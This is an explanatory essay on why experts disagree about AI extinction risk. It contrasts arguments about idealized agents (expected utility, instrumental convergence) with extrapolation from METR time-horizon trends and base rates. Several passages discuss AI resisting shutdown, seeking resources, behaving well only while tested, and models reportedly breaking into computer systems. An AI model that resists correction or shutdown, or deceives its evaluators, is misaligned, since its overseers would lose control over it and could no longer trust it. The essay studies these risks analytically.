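# Trust in Theory or in Extrapolation as an Explanation of Disagreement about AI Risk

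## Two ways of judging AI risk, and the claim that they explain who believes what

Researchers, forecasters and technology executives disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They also disagree about narrower questions, such as when much stronger systems will arrive and whether people will be able to correct them, and a person's view on one of these questions tends to predict their views on the rest. One proposed explanation is that some people trust step-by-step argument about what any highly capable agent would do, while others trust extrapolation from existing AI systems and from the past.

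Two engineers might disagree about whether a future AI system, far more capable than its makers, would let them switch it off. The first expects it to resist, despite never having seen a system do so. Whatever the system is trying to achieve, it will achieve less of it once it is off, so a system that plans well has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The second would rather measure how often today's models interfere when someone stops them, and whether that rate rises or falls from one model to the next. If the rate is low and falling, the second engineer expects the next models to comply too. The first thinks the rate has little bearing on the question, since no model measured was capable enough to gain by resisting. The second, in turn, gives little weight to the argument from goals, since nobody has shown that trained systems have goals of the kind it assumes.

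In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast about a real dispute roughly like this one. He had it with Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei held that if developers train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scale it up, the good behaviour will generalise. Irving expected a "phase shift" between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and pointed out that all the available data come from before it.

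Real people don't divide as neatly as the two engineers. Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. In about 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Amodei has worries too. He warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards, according to Veiga (2026) in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report.

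AI systems in late 2026 write software very well and produce new research mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an article in which a mathematician told *Le Monde* in October that OpenAI had "annihilated" a whole field of research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. Yet experts have no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, or when one might come.

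### Credences and cruxes

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for *Time*, Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and added that the number was not meant to be precise. Public credences like this are hard to compare because they are about different claims. Veiga reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. Klainerman mentions a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, but Williams made it conditional on no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

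A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's view of the overall risk. Suppose someone would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if they learned that good behaviour in training reliably carries over to stronger systems, and at 45% if they learned that it does not. If they now think reliable carry-over is 60% likely, their overall estimate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 45% = 21%. The question is a crux because 5% and 45% are so far apart. A question that could only move the total from 21% to 20% is not a crux for this person. Two people can therefore disagree about the answer to a question or about how much the answer matters.

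The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project built around such questions, with 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger. The institute called those who thought the risk high "concerned" and those who thought it low "skeptical", and these labels are useful because they are neutral. Six cruxes recur, and several also appear in the forum thread *List your AI X-risk cruxes*.

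- When will AI far beyond human ability arrive? Irving told Reed that it could come in roughly two to three years, while allowing that it might take 10 to 20. A later date leaves more time for safety research and for governments to act.
- How suddenly will it come? A jump from human level to far beyond it within months would leave little room to learn from mistakes. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) see a real risk of runaway acceleration as AI takes over AI research, whereas Klainerman denies that recent successes by themselves demonstrate any self-sustaining acceleration.
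- Will such systems pursue goals of their own? A system might keep working towards an aim that nobody gave it, or it might do the task in hand and stop. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two worldviews among AI experts that differ on much this point, "AI as an uncontrollable agent" and "AI as a controllable tool".
- Will good behaviour in training carry over to new conditions? Developers can train and test a model only in situations they are able to set up, and a much more capable model will meet others. Irving and Amodei differ on this one.
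- Would danger show itself in time? If flawed systems fail first in small and visible ways, developers can find the flaw and repair it. Irving expects the most basic disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course.
- How well would society respond? A warning helps only if companies and governments can act on it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that the world lacks the tools to slow the leading companies deliberately, while Irving thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to do it if they agreed.

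The same event can bear on several of these at once. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, though Veiga notes that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand. A concerned reader may take the break-ins as evidence that models already act on aims nobody gave them, while a skeptical reader may see an early, survivable failure of the kind that lets developers fix a fault before it matters.

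All six are questions of fact or forecast. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI, found that opponents on existential risk disagree about causes and predictions, not about which outcomes would be good. One underlying question it identifies is whether the historical pattern of people developing countermeasures to new dangers applies to a danger that allows no second chance. If the disagreement were mainly about values, a difference in how people form predictions could explain little of it.

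### Steinhardt's "Engineering" and "Philosophy"

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gave an early explicit statement of the divide in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). He distinguished two common approaches to safety risks from machine learning, which he called Engineering and Philosophy.

People who take the Engineering approach, as he defined it, draw on experience with existing and past systems. They work on problems that are already serious and on minor ones they expect to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about the limiting case of very advanced systems. They will consider thought experiments that make no sense for current models, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. They are willing to reason abstractly before many details are known,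 and they take only broad inspiration from current systems.

Engineers and philosophers both think that misaligned objectives, meaning goals in a system that differ from what its makers want, are an important problem and likely to grow. Engineers base this view on cases like Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers base it on conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Philosophers are also more confident in the view, and they think the problem could threaten humanity's existence. The two groups focus on different failures in unfamiliar conditions. For an engineer, a central example is a self-driving car that fails on an unusual road. A philosopher may expect more data to fix that failure and worry instead about situations where humans could not supply the right data even in principle.

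Steinhardt reported that committed engineers tended to find Philosophy confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers tended to think most Engineering work was at best irrelevant to long-term safety. He had started mostly on the Engineering side. By 2022 he thought that most machine-learning researchers significantly underrate Philosophy, and that the Engineering view, taken seriously, requires giving real weight to thought experiments, because machine-learning systems have changed in kind as they grew. But he still thought that philosophers underrate data, and he called neither approach satisfying.

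He later put numbers on this in *Anchor Weights for ML*, which lists the "anchors" from which one might reason about future systems and gives each a weight. Current machine learning gets 4, complex systems in general 3 and thought experiments 2, while evolution, the economy, humans and others get 0.5 or less. He would also accept giving thought experiments twice the weight of current systems. But he thought a ratio of five to one in either direction was indefensible, and believed many people hold such a ratio without saying so. With such weights, the divide becomes a matter of degree. A reader objected that the weights mean little apart from a specific question, since future systems will resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete questions are better, but defended the list as a quick way to reveal hidden disagreements.

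Readers of the original post disputed the labels too. One pointed out that AI research has drawn on both engineering and philosophy for decades, so it is odd to set the two against each other. Another argued that people worried about existential risk use only a narrow engineering approach, which treats every safety problem as a possible machine-learning research problem. These are fair criticisms of the labels, but they don't affect the underlying contrast between evidence from existing systems and arguments about systems that don't exist.

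### The common-cause hypothesis

Steinhardt wrote mainly about how to do safety research. He said that the two approaches lead to very different predictions about the main risks and the right remedies. That comes close to explaining why people disagree, but he did not extend the claim to every crux.

A theoretical argument reasons from general principles about agents, goals or optimization to a conclusion about future AI. Trend extrapolation means predicting that a measured quantity or behaviour will keep changing, or stay the same, as it has so far. People who favour it often also favour base rates, which are how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. A methodological temperament is a lasting tendency to trust one kind of reasoning over another across many questions. The common-cause hypothesis is that people's positions on the cruxes of AI risk are correlated because they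 differ in methodological temperament.

"Correlated" here means that a person's answer to one question helps to predict their answers to others. If opinion split evenly on each of the six cruxes and the answers were uncorrelated, only one person in 32 would be concerned on all six or skeptical on all six. If such people are much more common than that, something connects the answers, and the hypothesis is that temperament does. This involves two claims, that the temperaments exist and that they cause the positions. Whether a temperament can be justified is a further question.

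The temperaments exist only if people favor the same method across many questions, ideally including some that aren't about AI, rather than choosing a method afresh for each one. Irving is hard to classify. He expects a phase shift that no present data could reveal, but when he told Reed why superintelligence might come soon, he cited the wide range of software engineering and AI research that current models can already do.

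The causal claim is harder to establish because it requires more than correlation. The leaning has to come first, and the same person with the opposite leaning would have to hold different positions. The answers could be correlated for other reasons. Some cruxes are linked by their content. For example, if superintelligence arrives suddenly, dangers have less time to become apparent. Knowledge may also matter, since Field found notably less concern among experts who had never heard of terms such as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. This difference might reflect what people have read rather than how they reason, although temperament could affect what they choose to read. And there may be no single cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Crux List* that "there is no compact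 central disagreement", only many that interact. But he counted instincts and heuristics among the things people bring to the debate, which leaves room for temperament as one influence among several.

Whether a temperament can be justified is a separate question. A leaning towards theory or towards trends might be a defensible prior (the credence a person starts with before considering a given body of evidence) or a commitment that its holder has never examined. Even if temperament fully explained why Irving and Amodei disagree about how good behaviour generalises, one of them could have better reasons for trusting his method. Those reasons would have to come from outside the dispute, for instance from how well each kind of reasoning has done on questions that are now settled.

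## Trusting theoretical argument about idealized agents

The engineer who expects a capable AI to resist being switched off is reasoning about an idealized agent, one imagined to pursue its goals consistently and without error. People who trust theoretical argument revise their credences substantially in response to this kind of reasoning, even when no existing system has behaved as predicted.

The reasoning usually mixes a theorem, an idealized model and an informal chain of plausible steps, which deserve different amounts of trust. A theorem is proved from its axioms, so it is certain, but it applies only to things that satisfy those axioms. An idealized model simplifies the real thing and may or may not resemble it. A physicist who ignores friction will get good answers for a sled on ice and bad ones for a sled on gravel, and she cannot determine by proof which surface the sled is on.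 In an informal chain, each step looks likely but is not proved. If five steps are each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five hold is about 59%, although the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

### From a money pump to a prediction about AI

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap what it holds for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. After three swaps the agent has A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes that such a trader exists and that the agent judges each swap separately without noticing the pattern.

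An agent with orderly preferences would not fall for this. The four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, describe one kind of order in preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
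- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if someone could give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A lottery with a 50% chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a 50% chance of one with utility 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome with utility 4. No such numbers exist for the agent in the money pump, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

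The theorem does not mention AI or losing money. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, connected it to both in papers from 2007 and 2008. He argued that a system must maximize expected utility to avoid losing resources for nothing, and that a wide range of such systems would try to survive and acquire resources. Bostrom developed the later steps in *Superintelligence*. The combined argument is as follows.

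| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. An agent with circular preferences that accepts every swap it likes can lose money for nothing. | Proved |
| 2. An agent that breaks any of the four axioms is open to some loss of this kind. | Assumed, and disputed |
| 3. Advanced AI will not be open to such losses. | Assumed |
| 4. Advanced AI will therefore act as an expected utility maximizer. | Proved, if steps 2 and 3 hold |
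| 5. Its utilities will attach to states of the wider world, and will differ from what people want. | Assumed |
| 6. Survival, resources and unchanged goals would help it achieve most such goals. | Plausible; formal results depend on the model |
| 7. It will therefore pursue them, at people's expense if necessary. | Assumed, and disputed |
| 8. It will succeed, and people will lose control or die. | Assumed |

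Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about AI for two decades, has defended step 3. He argues that strong enough optimization will remove any wasteful behaviour that people could predict in advance, because better, less wasteful behaviour is available. This is a reasonable expectation when the waste causes the system losses in practice, but it is less persuasive when the losses would occur only in situations the system never meets.

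People often overlook step 5. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer of a utility function that gives the highest utility to the history in which it twitches. So a system isn't dangerous just because some utility function fits its behaviour. It becomes dangerous when it values something, like paperclips, that it could have more of by taking over other people's resources.

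Steps 6 and 7 contain the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom starts from his orthogonality thesis, that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He then lists means that would serve most of these goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, getting smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. It would calculate no more if someone switched it off, and it would pursue something else if someone changed its goal. People might do either, and they also occupy land and use energy that could power computers. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence, though he hedged many of his claims.

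### Whether a rational agent must maximize expected utility

For about fifteen years, AI safety writers cited "coherence theorems" in support of step 2. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the cited theorems and found that none establishes step 2. "Dutch book" arguments show only that an agent whose credences break the rules of probability can be certain to lose money, and they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences.

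Thornley's main target was the completeness axiom, which rules out what he calls preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two things when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer the egg.

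An agent with this gap in its preferences can avoid being exploited by a trader if it never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Suppose it holds the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between that pair and the album. It could swap the pair for the album and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar, though its preferences don't force it to make either swap. An agent following the policy would refuse the second swap, because it likes the egg alone less than the egg and dollar it gave up. Thornley showed that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent avoids the loss even though no utility function can represent its preferences.

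The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. He holds that options no longer available cannot affect what it is rational to choose now. Thornley answers that step 2 must support a prediction about what advanced systems will do, and that these systems could easily take past options into account. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they offer no independent support if completeness fails.

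Some readers thought Thornley had attacked a straw man. One objected that the theorems are real and plainly relevant to coherence. This critic also pointed out that a very powerful AI could break the axioms in some tiny way that never matters, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't look foolish. Thornley said he was working on it, and in 2024 he proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build agents that don't resist being shut down. The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page now also lists a "simple toy coherence theorem" by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

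Thornley is right that the cited theorems don't prove step 2. But an AI that can't choose between eggs and albums might still seek power whenever power is useful, so this reduces the risk less than it might seem. His result matters more as a design idea, since it suggests that competent agents don't all have to take the same form.

### Whether most goals lead to the same means

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have desires and that, without careful design, these would amount to a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow then asked what could be predicted about its choices.

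Gallow distinguishes between something being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to get it, because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

In Gallow's model, each possible outcome has a score for how much the agent wants it. We expect no outcome to score higher than another, and knowing one score doesn't help us predict the others. So the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if only one of them acquires resources. But the model does produce three biases in other kinds of choice.

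With three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose an action with predictable results. An action's expected utility is an average of the scores of its possible outcomes, and an average tends to vary less than a single score. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an action has a standard deviation of σ√(Σp²), where p is the probability of each outcome. That equals σ for an action with one certain result and σ/2 for an action with four equally likely results. The wider spread makes the certain action more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, three actions have chances of being chosen of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

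The agent also tends to keep its options open. For example, a game might offer ten prizes, a different one each day, and end when the agent takes one. If the prizes' scores come from the same distribution, the first is the agent's favourite only one time in ten, so the agent usually waits. The agent also tends to preserve its current desires, because with different desires it might later choose something it now likes less.

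None of these biases amounts to a drive for survival or power. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will tend to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. Gallow concludes that the biases give Bostrom's claim weak support at best. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require even goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

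A defender of Bostrom can object to drawing an AI's goals at random. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, many different futures score highly for the same reason, and in most of them the AI controls a lot of metal. Gallow's model treats every future's score as independent, so such goals are extremely rare in it. The model also lets the agent care about its own actions, so an AI calculating pi might dislike pausing to seize resources. Many earlier formal studies assumed a "small world", in which different actions can lead to the same outcome and the agent doesn't care which one brings it about. Gallow has a good reason for rejecting that assumption, since real agents can care about what they do. But the result depends heavily on which goals the model makes likely. Neither the uniform draw nor the paperclip maximizer is based on studying how training shapes goals, and Gallow calls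 for careful empirical work on that question.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made a similar complaint in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He distrusted arguments of the form "most possible designs are dangerous, so we will probably build a dangerous one". Most possible aeroplanes also have at least one window open. If an aeroplane has 100 windows, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of open and closed has them all closed, yet manufacturers have no trouble building that one. Garfinkel said that to predict what people will build, you have to ask whether the process that produces it favours benign designs.

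He also thought that the classic arguments relied too much on vague, abstract concepts, such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals", and on toy thought experiments whose value as evidence was unclear. In one, a machine follows a badly worded instruction with disastrous results, because human preferences are too subtle to write down. But machines learn to recognise faces from examples, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do it.

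One weakness of the comparison with aeroplanes is that an open window shows up in testing, whereas an AI with the wrong goal might behave well in tests because it understands that it is being tested. A system could also learn exactly what people want without caring about it. These replies show why one can't assume that training works like aircraft manufacture, though they don't show that it will produce bad goals. Garfinkel still thought that AI safety was among the most valuable things to work on.

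### Whether a deep theory must make successful predictions

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had doubts close to Garfinkel's about expected utility, and put them to Yudkowsky in a long written conversation in 2021. They began with a forecast from Yudkowsky's early writing, which had concentrated on recursive self-improvement, where an AI repeatedly improves its own design. Deep learning then produced rapid progress without it, largely through more computing power. Ngo took this as a warning that even powerful abstractions apply less well in the messy real world. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been about what happens once an AI is capable enough, and that it might still be correct about that, but something else had happened first. Ngo answered that anyone who forecasts from such an argument also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that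 people should learn to state that assumption out loud.

Ngo then asked which successful advance predictions expected utility theory had made, since he would expect a deep theory to give insight in unexpected areas. Yudkowsky offered everyday examples. People want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they look for a way around it. Ngo was not persuaded, saying that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already knew, and that advance prediction is almost the only reliable protection against this.

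Yudkowsky thought this standard was unfair to simple theories, which get no credit for predictions that look like common sense. He also said that we have only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and we have already seen what both did. Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of successful predictions more worrying. Yudkowsky does give weight to advance predictions. In a later conversation with Ngo, he counted the abilities of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as some evidence for Amodei's view because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction.

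Yudkowsky's model of a trustworthy theory is thermodynamics, which lets a physicist reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the blueprint. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* describes what he calls deep knowledge as a compressed explanation of which hypotheses turn out to be right, useful mainly for ruling out what cannot work. But he didn't claim a physicist's certainty about AI. He told Ngo that they wouldn't be having the debate if this were a matter of thermodynamics. He would say only that things look a certain way, and stay alert for a surprise.

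In the comments on the 2021 conversation, Wentworth tried to give Ngo the advance prediction he wanted. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, and a cell that did both at once would waste energy, much like the agent that pays three cents to end up where it started. Wentworth said that expected utility theory predicts more than the absence of such loops. At any given time, one should be able to assign a value to every chemical in the cell's metabolism such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. He knew of no experiments that had tested this. If a cell appeared to break the rule, he would expect the waste to serve some unknown purpose, and if it served none, he would count that heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful. However, it is indirect evidence about AI, because a cell can use its resources efficiently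 without planning anything.

Another commenter suggested that the successes of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, might count as predictions of the theory. Much of that field uses an equation that sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the best next step. Ngo said he would need to think more about how much this supported Yudkowsky's position. The successes show that engineers can build useful systems around expected utility, but not that a large neural network will come to pursue a goal of its own.

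Others in the thread argued that a deep theory can be true and still not apply to a given system. The rules of addition, for example, are always true, but addition is the wrong tool where the order of operations matters. Ngo compared asking how expected utility is wrong about AI to asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money flows, and markets can be turbulent, but that doesn't make the equations apply. He admitted the comparison was exaggerated. Yudkowsky replied that the right question is how we know that a real system ends up close to the abstraction, and Ngo agreed, so long as the abstraction is clear enough to test.

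They still disagreed about who had the burden of proof. One of Yudkowsky's defenders said that a critic must identify a specific difference between the theory and future AI and explain why it undermines the conclusion. Ngo replied that this rule would oblige people to accept every grand theory of AI they couldn't immediately refute, including theories that treat AI as the next stage of capitalism. His point is strong where outsiders are concerned. Yudkowsky often says that people can't see the force of his theory until they have done exercises he doesn't know how to prescribe, and a reader of *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* complained that this amounts to "trust me". Another comment on that post pointed out that Einstein, a favourite example of armchair reasoning, spent more than a year on a wrong path towards general relativity and turned back partly because his calculations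 didn't match the orbit of Mercury.

### When the method is strong and when it is weak

Theoretical argument about idealized agents is strongest when selection or training pushes real agents toward the behavior it assumes. Bacteria that waste energy tend to lose out to those that don't, so a theory of efficient agents has a good chance of describing the survivors. An AI company has a similar reason to train out costly mistakes, but less reason to train out a harmless inconsistency. Theoretical argument also works better for finding flaws than for making forecasts, because one counterexample can show that a proposed safety measure fails, and checking it takes only a few steps. Theory may also be the only guide when the relevant systems don't exist yet and may differ in kind from existing ones, as Irving expects of superintelligence.

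Theoretical argument about idealized agents is weakest when its main terms have no exact meaning, when its conclusion depends on a modelling choice that nobody can check, or when many uncertain steps separate the theorem from the forecast. It is also a poor source of dates and probabilities. Physicists can rely on long chains of reasoning because observations, such as those of Mercury's orbit, correct them along the way. AI theorists have fewer such checks, and none yet on superintelligence.

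The strength of a theoretical argument can depend on what it is used to show. It takes very little theory to establish that a system that plans well and cares only about some distant outcome usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. To predict that a particular company's next model will resist shutdown, one also has to know that training gave it such a goal, that it would see an opportunity to resist, and that resisting would serve that goal better than complying. These are facts about trained systems that can't be derived from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

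## Extrapolating from existing AI systems and from the past

Facts about trained systems have to come from observing them, and people who distrust theoretical argument often say they prefer empirical evidence. But "empirical" covers three different practices.

- Continuing a measured trend: someone plots a quantity over time and extends the line.
- Carrying over observed behaviour: someone assumes that stronger models will act as current ones do. Amodei's view that good behaviour generalises as models grow, as Irving tells it, is of this kind.
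- Using base rates: someone asks how often an outcome followed past technologies, and expects AI to be similar.

Extrapolating from existing AI systems and extrapolating from past trends can give opposite answers. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The next models will be bad at this too if they behave like existing ones, but they will soon be good at it if the trend in the length of task that models can complete continues and applies to such work.

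Extrapolating from the behaviour of current AI systems also conflicts with extrapolating from the base rates of past technologies. Chatbots seldom seriously harm their users, which suggests that stronger models seldom will either. But cars and aeroplanes killed many people before their makers learned to build safer ones, so someone who treats AI as one more technology should expect serious accidents.

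Base rates and trends lead to different forecasts of how fast AI will bring change. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so a forecaster who puts AI in the same class will expect slow change. One who extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete will expect that, by the end of 2028, AI will complete projects that take a person about two years.

### Projecting the length of task that AI can complete

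That last forecast uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve relating the AI's probability of success to the time a task takes people, and the horizon is the time at which that probability is 50%.

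The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the AI itself is usually several times faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

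METR's latest figures appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing *The Information*, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

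If the horizon is now H hours and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) hours after t months. With H = 40, d = 3.6 and t = 24, the horizon doubles 6.7 times and grows about a hundredfold to roughly 4,100 hours, or about two years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR (2026) had published three other doubling times in January, each based on a different stretch of the data. All four projections in the table start from 40 hours.

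| Trend used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | About 530 hours, or three months of work |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | About 1,900 hours, or one year |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 100-fold | About 4,100 hours, or two years |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | About 12,000 hours, or six years |

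Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, but by March thought even that was much too low.

Any of these projections also makes several assumptions.

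- Growth will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But a curve that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first, and early data say almost nothing about where it will flatten.
- The starting point is about right. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates as well.
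- Equal multiples are equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.
- The tasks resemble the work that matters. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. Its researchers have found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.
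- Success half the time is good enough. A company that gives AI a two-year project may want better odds than that.

Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on the extrapolation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

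### Why an extrapolation needs a theory

The data don't determine which quantity to extrapolate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons like METR's with OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI performance on real work inside those companies. Naam estimated the horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concluded that it was time for AI theorists to become AI empiricists.

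But the METR chart is also empirical. METR's tasks are a reasonable guide to whether AI can write a well-specified program, while OpenAI's records are a better guide to how much AI is speeding up research at OpenAI. The quantity relevant to the risk of catastrophe might be neither of these, and identifying it requires some account of how a catastrophe would happen.

The same goes for the conditions under which a trend holds. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. A person who expects the trend to extend to choosing research directions therefore has to assume either that skill at checkable tasks transfers or that developers will find another way to train judgment. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's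 January update, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027 and gave a causal reason, that reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The doubling time reported in November still amounts to growth of about tenfold a year. The post also said that the recent pace suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, so extrapolating from trends is not necessarily reassuring.

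Base rates require a choice of reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much this choice can matter. If an outcome has occurred in s of n past cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will occur in the next one. If AI belongs with 50 major technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, the rule gives 1/52, or about 2%. If AI instead belongs with the arrival of species much more intelligent than all the others, the only past case is *Homo sapiens*, which drove many other species to extinction, and the rule gives 2/3.

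I would be a mistake to believe either number.

Neither class is a random sample, and if a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to count it. The example shows only that the choice of class can matter more than the record within it.

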